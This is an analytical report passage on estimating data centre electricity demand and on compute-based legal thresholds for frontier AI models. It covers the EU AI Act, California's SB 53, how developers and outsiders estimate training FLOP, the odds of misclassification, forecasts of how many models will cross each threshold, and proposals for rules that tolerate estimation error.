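In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues turn several forecasts into a range. They started from 4.3 GW of data centres in four US states and collected 15 published growth rates for the years to 2030, from 7% to 27% a year. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew one rate at random for the years to 2030 and another for 2030 to 2035, calculated the result, and repeated this 100,000 times. Five years of growth at the lowest rate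 gives 6 GW, and at the highest rate 14 GW. The utilities' plans add up to 13 GW in 2030, and the team found that the utilities' forecasts were higher than the vast majority of its simulations.

Running the simulation many times doesn't make its inputs better. The 15 growth rates come from only seven organisations, and four of the rates are from the IEA, yet the simulation treats each rate as equally likely. The team also assumes that the region will grow like the country or the world, although data centre growth is very uneven. Utility filings suggest a starting point of 5.1 to 6.7 GW, and using 6.7 GW would raise every result by 56%. The table of utility forecasts is labelled in megawatts, but its figures are in gigawatts, so anyone who used the labelled unit would understate the region's demand a thousandfold.

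These weaknesses are easy to find because the team published its inputs. In a guide for regulators written with GridLab in March 2026, Koomey and his colleagues call for the same openness from utilities. They urge regulators to examine the assumptions behind any utility forecast of explosive growth, especially those about computing demand, efficiency and duplicate requests.

A forecast that others can check might look like this example, which uses the Berkeley team's central figure and an invented range: "US data centres will use about 650 TWh in 2030, with a 90% range of 325 to 1,300 TWh. This includes cooling but not cryptocurrency mining. The forecast depends most on the number of AI chips installed. We will review it in 2028 and compare it with measured consumption in 2031." Readers can then see what the forecast covers, what new information should change their view and when to look at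 it again.

The early review matters because a forecast for 2030 also implies figures for earlier years. Growth at a constant percentage rate from about 190 TWh in 2024 to 650 TWh in 2030 would bring use to about 350 TWh in 2027. If actual use that year were 250 TWh, planners would have three years to react.

It also helps to decide in advance which source will settle the question, because agencies revise their estimates of past years too. For US electricity, the obvious choice would be the EIA's proposed survey, adjusted for the small sites it leaves out.

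RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty* reports that the association of US state utility regulators now recommends this kind of back-testing against actual outcomes. E3 (2025) also calls for continuous feedback on how forecasts perform, but E3 employs Bessasparis, so this is not independent support.

One miss proves little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. Repeated misses show that the ranges are too narrow, and misses on the same side show a bias. Todd made five formal forecasts in 2025. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, and two were far above them. Five forecasts are too few to measure a bias precisely, but they gave him a reason to widen his ranges and raise his central estimates.

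## Setting legal thresholds on estimated quantities

The main laws on advanced AI set thresholds for the number of FLOP used to train a model. No meter records this number, so a developer's legal duties depend on an estimate. A forecaster can publish a range, but under these laws each model is either above the threshold or below it.

### Where the lines are

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as a systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. American laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

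| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | Evaluation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines on the Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy | Not binding, but the basis for enforcement |
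| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety publications, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; computing clusters of 10^20 operations a second | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
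| Texas grid rules | 75 MW | Grid study before connection | In force |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy reports | In force |

The 10^26 threshold also appears in a bill before the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

Legal thresholds can also lose their conditions when they are repeated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the threshold in SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, as a training cost of $100 million. The threshold required both that cost and more than 10^26 FLOP.

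The revoked order's limit on clusters was ambiguous by a factor of two because it did not specify a number format. Nvidia's H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the limit was about 101,000 H100s if measured in 16-bit operations and half that if measured in 8-bit operations. At full speed, a cluster at the limit would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

Power thresholds are easier to check because a meter can show what a finished site draws, but Texas applies its threshold to planned demand. The two power rules also measure different things. Europe counts the computing equipment, while Texas counts the load on the grid, which includes cooling. A site with 60 MW of computing equipment would draw 90 MW at the industry's average overhead and 65 MW at Google's, so it could fall above or below the Texas threshold.

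### How developers estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One counts operations from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the two operations per parameter that a model needs for each token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters during training. The other method starts from the hardware:

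training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

DeepSeek published the inputs for both methods in its report on V3. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2.8 million chip-hours, at the chip's 16-bit speed and 50% utilisation, give 5.0 × 10^24. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and the Commission wants every operation counted equally, whatever the format. At the chip's 8-bit speed, the same chip-hours give 1.0 × 10^25, which is the EU threshold. The first estimate is the best because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

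The assumed rate of hardware utilisation can decide a model's legal class. Epoch AI's methods document, *Estimation*, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%. The European Commission assumes 50% in its own examples. For an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on older Nvidia hardware, it calculates about 10^23 FLOP, just over its threshold for general-purpose models. At 30% utilisation, the estimate would be 6.5 × 10^22, well below the threshold.

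The Commission chose 10^23 because models with about a billion parameters typically need that much compute to train. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, almost a factor of nine. It had proposed a different value in its consultation but changed it after excluding models that academic and non-profit groups had trained for research.

Developers also have to decide which computing to count toward the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's general rule is to include everything that contributes to the model's abilities. That covers generating private synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training), including samples the developer discards. Suppose a model generates 100 equally long samples and trains on the best ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the full count is about 260 units. Leaving out the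 90 discarded samples would reduce it to about 80.

Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, research done only to inform staff, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one. California's law counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data. The correct compute total for the same model can therefore differ between the two laws.

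The exclusion of research greatly affects estimates of FLOP inferred from spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. Inferring the FLOP of those runs from the whole budget would give a figure about ten times too high.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must report the estimate to two significant figures and document their assumptions. A developer could therefore report 8.0 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. If an estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

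### What outsiders can estimate

A developer can look up how many chips it used and for how long, but outsiders often have to reconstruct both from news reports or work backwards from test scores. Epoch AI sorts its estimates by confidence and gives each class a 90% range. The range extends a factor of 3 either way for the most confident class, 10 for the middle class, and 31 for the speculative class.

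Epoch AI also lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It rates nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and eight of the speculative entries have no number. The list puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and marks the estimate low-precision, although Epoch AI's guide to its methods uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. An uncertainty of a factor of 31 would put GPT-4 between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

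For models whose developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that size can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. In both cases, a regulator relying on test scores would have wrongly suspected the developer of exceeding the threshold.

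A model's compute estimate can depend on one assumption, as with Inflection AI's Inflection-2.5. The company reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. It later wrote that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25 anyway because it scored better than Inflection-2. That is a reasonable guess, but a better training method could also explain the scores. The legal threshold is also "greater than" 10^25, while Epoch AI's list includes models at exactly that figure, so the law might not cover either model even if the estimates are right.

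Six of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate are close enough to the threshold that a 30% error could put them below it.

### A model just under the line

Suppose the best estimate for a model is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 90% range of a factor of 2 either way, from 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25. A yes-or-no classification based on the best estimate would put the model under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the model could still be over it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the top of the 90% range is 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. The threshold is 1.25 times the estimate, which is 0.53 standard deviations above the centre, so the model has about a 30% chance of exceeding it.

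The chance depends on who made the estimate:

| Uncertainty of the estimate (90% range) | Chance that the model is above 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3, about the Commission's margin | 8% |
| Factor of 2 | 30% |
| Factor of 3, Epoch AI's best class | 37% |
| Factor of 10, its middle class | 44% |
| Factor of 31, its speculative class | 46% |

The first row assumes the Commission's margin is a 90% range, which the guidelines do not specify. As the uncertainty grows, the chance approaches 50% and the estimate stops being useful for classifying the model. With a factor of 2, an estimate must be below 5 × 10^24 or above 2 × 10^25 to give 95% confidence in the model's class.

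### What a wrong classification costs

If a model above the threshold is treated as one below it, its developer has no legal duty to evaluate it or report its failures, and the public bears the risk. The developer also risks a fine from the Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with turnover of €20 million, that is three quarters of a year's turnover.

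The opposite mistake, treating a model below the threshold as if it were above, costs the developer money for evaluations and paperwork. It also leaves the regulator less time to examine other models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Brussels unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect.

A developer that knows the costs of missed and unnecessary notifications can work out when to notify. If a missed notification costs nine times as much as an unnecessary one, notifying is cheaper whenever the chance of exceeding the threshold is above 10%. If the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, the chance reaches 10% at an estimate of about 5.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

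The law does not set such a probability. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The guidelines add that providers can learn this before training ends, because companies reserve chips in advance, and that they should estimate their training compute before the main run starts. A provider may have to notify the Commission if meeting the threshold is "reasonably likely", but the guidelines do not say whether a 30% chance is enough.

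### How many models will cross each line

As training runs get larger, more models exceed a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts total AI compute, divides it between training and other uses, and then splits the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning ran this calculation 1,000 times with different inputs. The table gives their median forecasts of the number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges.

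| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The estimate of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but this agreement is only weak confirmation because both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models.

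So far the forecast for the lower threshold looks about right. Kumar and Manning put the number of models above 10^25 at 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 a year later. Epoch AI lists 33, the latest from mid-2025, halfway between those dates. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out, so the true count at that point could have been as high as 55. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

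Kumar and Manning also checked their method by using it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within its 90% ranges. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check shows only that it can reproduce data it has already used.

The forecasts for the 10^26 FLOP threshold could prove too high. In July 2026, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's data was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 had already reached an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 by February 2025, so the known record had barely risen in 17 months, although training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Developers may have shifted more of their computing to experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports heavy spending on finding better training recipes before companies commit to a large run. Developers may also have made larger runs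 without disclosing them.

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP differs from the number the EU regulates. Some of these models are available only in China, so the AI Act does not cover them. The Commission also counts all later versions that a company builds on the same large training run as one model. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, and that list would be a better check on the forecasts than any outside estimate.

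### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known case against these thresholds in 2024. She argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and that fixed thresholds were likely to fail. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a threshold that covers the most capable models one year misses equally capable ones later.

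The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. In Kumar and Manning's summary, training compute correlates with a model's abilities and is easier to quantify than other inputs, so regulators can use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on industry is low, because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year.

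Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a model crosses the threshold. If crossing it only prompts a regulator to ask questions, a loose link between compute and risk is tolerable. Under the AI Act, crossing it triggers the full set of duties at once, unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. Hooker's objection is much stronger against that use of a threshold. Compute is also far easier for developers to quantify than for anyone checking on them.

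The evidence supports a loose correlation between training compute and capability. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That figure excludes reasoning models, for which Epoch AI expected a different relationship. Grok 4's first training stage used more data than any earlier model's, according to Transformer, but evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

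Developers can also raise a model's abilities without raising its training count much. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, from work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing components of other models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more computing on each answer

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run, and using more compute per answer requires no training. *Beyond Training* compares the existing regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses to answer. The rules were designed when most of a model's ability came from its first, large training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls training compute a good example of a proxy going wrong, since reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use have become more important.

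These objections show that a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models, but the models it catches may still be the right ones to examine. None of the other measures is as easy to apply before a model exists. Test scores are available only after training, and developers can choose which ones to publish.

### Rules that tolerate error

A threshold does less damage when a small error in the estimate has small consequences, and a reporting band is one way to achieve this. A law could leave models below 5 × 10^24 FLOP alone, require a short report from those between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, and impose the full duties only above that. The developer in the earlier example, with its estimate of 8 × 10^24, would report the estimate, the method and the range. A mistake at the lower edge would only mean that a short report was filed unnecessarily or not filed. However, nine of the 25 models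 with estimates on Epoch AI's list would no longer face the full duties, unless the regulator could move a model up after reading its report. The EU guidelines include only part of this approach, since developers below the line should monitor their computing closely but don't have to tell the Commission what they find.

The EU relies mainly on a rebuttable presumption. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using test results, forecasts and design details. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising safeguards is not enough, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission can later reverse a decision to accept the argument if the facts change.

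This procedure corrects only one kind of error, where a model is above the threshold but should not be covered. The Commission itself has to designate capable models that fall below the threshold. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, based on an internal document, that the Commission had put off work on the criteria for these designations. The Commission still has the general criteria in an annex to the Act, but companies have a clearer way to get models out of the systemic-risk class than the Commission has to add them.

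Regular revision can correct an outdated threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date (European Commission, *Article 51*, as of 27 July 2026). A LexisNexis summary, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. In July the threshold was still 10^25. California's law requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, although only the legislature can change them.

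An automatic formula would avoid the delay but could set the threshold far too high. Lawmakers agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, when training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. A threshold that rose at that rate would reach between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 by December 2026, above every known training run, so the law would cover no known model.

Kumar and Manning consider a threshold tied to the largest model to date instead of a trend. Covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, which would help a regulator plan its staffing. But the threshold would then depend on the estimate for one company's model, and if that estimate were three times too high, the threshold would be too. A regulator would therefore need the developer's own records for the largest training run.

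Lawmakers can also combine compute with something that companies already measure. California and New York add annual revenue, which accountants audit, so a doubtful FLOP count alone does not subject a university or small start-up to the heaviest duties, but a small company with a very capable model also avoids them. Requiring both conditions covers fewer models by mistake but misses more. Applying the law when either condition is met has the opposite effect.

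*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests also counting inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer. Its formula, which it describes as imperfect, is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in computing per answer would count as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. This would close the gap that *Beyond Training* identifies, but inference compute varies with each question and with the user's settings. The regulator would have to specify a standard task for measuring it, or two honest developers could report very different totals for similar models.
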